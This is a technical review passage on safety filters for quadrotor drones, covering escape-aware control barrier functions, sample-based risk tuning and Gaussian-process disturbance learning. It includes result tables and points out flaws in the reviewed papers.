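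### Drones that must turn before they can brake

A quadrotor brakes by tilting until its thrust points away from the obstacle. Many filters compute a safe acceleration, and a separate controller with no safety constraints handles the tilting. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead applies the filter directly to thrust and torque. The drone did not collide in 300 random simulated environments or in hardware flight, and the filter finished each calculation within the 4 ms available.

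Shi, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, calculate what happens when a barrier function ignores the time needed to tilt. The standard stopping barrier compares the distance to the obstacle with v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the greatest braking acceleration. Their simulated drone can brake at 22 m/s² but turns at no more than 3.05 radians (175 degrees) per second. If φ is the angle between its thrust and the escape direction, the thrust cannot slow the approach until φ falls to 90 degrees. By then the drone has covered at least

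(φ − π/2)·v/ω,

where ω is the greatest turning rate and φ starts above π/2. At 5 m/s the stopping barrier requires 0.6 m. If the thrust points straight at the obstacle, the drone travels 2.6 m before it can begin to brake.

The escape-aware barrier therefore depends on the last thrust command as well as on position and speed. It requires a free distance of

vτ + ½Dτ² + (v + Dτ)²/(2A).

Here τ is the time allowed for delays and turning, D is the acceleration toward the obstacle during that time, and A is the braking acceleration afterwards. Both accelerations include the worst permitted gust, 1.5 m/s². The guarantee therefore assumes a known limit on the disturbance and involves no probability. The table gives the closing speeds each method allows with 4 m of free distance. The last column comes from simulating one fixed escape manoeuvre.

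| Angle between thrust and escape direction | Stopping barrier | Escape-aware barrier | Simulated escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 13.3 m/s | 11.7 m/s | 13.1 m/s |
| 90° | 13.3 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 8.3 m/s |
| 180° | 13.3 m/s | About 0 | 0.8 m/s |

The stopping barrier allows speeds from which the drone cannot escape, while the new barrier is overly cautious. At 90 degrees, the angle for a level drone beside a vertical wall, the new barrier allows only 16 percent of the speed from which the drone can escape in simulation. The first figure in the new barrier's column is too high for the printed settings, because the formula allows at most about 10 m/s with the stated control delay of 0.1 seconds.

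Shi and colleagues built the barrier into a predictive controller that plans 20 steps, or 2 seconds, ahead and applies the constraint at every step. In the head-on test, an obstacle approached at constant speed while the wind kept changing. The controller had no information about the wind except its limit.

| Controller | Completed, of 30 runs | Typical closest distance | Path | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
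| Escape-aware | 30 | 3.26 m | 39.6 m | 8.2 s |
| Distance only | 28 | 2.16 m | 32.5 m | 6.3 s |
| Backup manoeuvre, checked one step ahead | 28 | 0.80 m | 29.3 m | 5.8 s |

The escape-aware drone flew 22 percent farther and took 30 percent longer than the baseline drone, whose barrier used only distance. The baseline spent 7.5 percent of its approach at distances and speeds from which it could not have escaped if its thrust had pointed at the obstacle. Its thrust never pointed that far the wrong way, and the simulated escape worked from every state its barrier had accepted. The baseline still risked having the wrong tilt at one of those distances and speeds. It failed twice and the escape-aware drone never failed, but a difference that small would arise by chance about half the time, so it does not show that the baseline was less safe.

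The extra time is also specific to the head-on case. When the obstacle turned, the escape-aware drone finished in 5.8 seconds and the baseline in 6.8. When the goal was behind the obstacle, the two drones' times and distances differed by less than 5 percent.

Planning ahead mattered as much as the formula. The backup baseline used an escape condition at least as accurate as that formula, but checked it only one step ahead, when the drone was often already close to the obstacle and badly tilted. The baseline collided in six of the 30 runs that used the turning obstacle. When Shi and colleagues applied their own constraint to the first step alone, the drone completed only 57 percent of the head-on runs.

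Their theorem shows that an escape exists from the present state, but it does not show that the controller will find a permitted control at every later step. It also neglects the short time the rotors need to reduce thrust. This delay can use up a few tenths of a metre of clearance, which is more than the 15 cm reserve but much less than the distances the drone kept in the tests. Accounting for all of this lost distance made the controller so restrictive that it failed 45 percent of the head-on runs.

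### Setting the risk by the number of samples

A designer who accepts some risk can plan for sampled scenarios instead of the worst gust, as with the robot on the ramp. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Sharma and Sivaranjani, 2023) does this for a simulated quadcopter that flies around an obstacle whose position is uncertain by up to 0.1 units. The number of sampled positions sets the permitted risk. The last column gives the number of samples that the exact formula requires for two controls and 99 percent confidence.

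| Permitted risk per step | Samples used | Samples required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 216 | 64 |
| 5% | 484 | 130 |
| 1% | 3,045 | 662 |
| 0.1% | 39,618 | About 6,600 |

At higher permitted risks, the quadcopter took a more direct path and sometimes entered the safety margin around the obstacle. At a permitted risk of 0.1 percent, it made a wide detour and took much longer. Sharma and Sivaranjani consider 5 percent the best compromise for this task.

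The sample count alone probably did not cause such a large change. If the position error is uniformly distributed, the largest of 216 samples typically falls only 0.001 units short of the limit, so using 39,618 samples can add almost nothing to the margin. The paths could differ this much if large errors are rare, but the paper does not specify such a distribution.

This probabilistic guarantee covers only one step at a time. At ten steps a second and a 5 percent risk per step, the proved chance of satisfying the constraint throughout a 10-second flight would be only 0.6 percent if the errors were independent. The actual risk may be far lower, because a stationary obstacle has the same position error at every step. The printed formula for the number of samples has an error in the logarithm, but the numbers in the table come from the correct version.

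### Gentler control with a learned disturbance

A drone can also fly fast near obstacles by following its planned path more accurately. Strong corrections reduce the tracking error but make the thrust and torque change abruptly. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (Colombo, Beckers and Giribet, 2026) measures aggressiveness by how strongly the commanded thrust and torques respond to a small tracking error. By this measure, a drone can fly fast without being aggressive. For height control alone, the measure is m·√(h₁² + h₂²), where m is the drone's mass and h₁ and h₂ are the gains on its height and vertical speed errors.

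Their controller learns the three unknown forces and three unknown torques on the drone from flight data. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate. The controller subtracts the predicted disturbance, so it has less to correct and its gains can be lower. In simulation, the drone had to end a 20-second flight within 10 cm of its target position. These are the results under the stronger of two disturbances.

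| Controller | Final position error | Typical rate of torque change, first 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Low gains | 35.1 cm | 5.7 N·m/s |
| High gains | 19.0 cm | 8.2 N·m/s |
| Highest gains tested | 13.4 cm | 10.9 N·m/s |
| Low gains with learned disturbance | 2.8 cm | 6.1 N·m/s |

Learning made the drone much more accurate with almost no increase in aggressiveness. But the learning program received the strength of the disturbance, which a real drone would not know in advance. The position error was larger early in the flight, peaking at about 44 cm with low gains and no learning, so the final error understates the room the drone needs.

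The guarantee is probabilistic and concerns tracking error rather than a barrier function. With at least a probability the designer chooses, the learned model is accurate enough throughout the operating region that the tracking error shrinks to within a set tolerance and stays there. This probability does not fall with flight time, because it is the probability that the model is accurate. The theorem achieves this by assuming that the disturbance is a fixed function of the drone's state, so it does not cover independent random gusts.

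The proof also understates the final error. It shows that a weighted sum of squared errors falls whenever the total error exceeds the tolerance, but that sum can fall while the total error grows. The correct limit is the tolerance times the square root of the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If that ratio is 4, the limit for a stated tolerance of 10 cm is 20 cm. The simulations do not test the probability either, since Colombo and colleagues chose the gains by trying a range of values instead of calculating them from the error bound.
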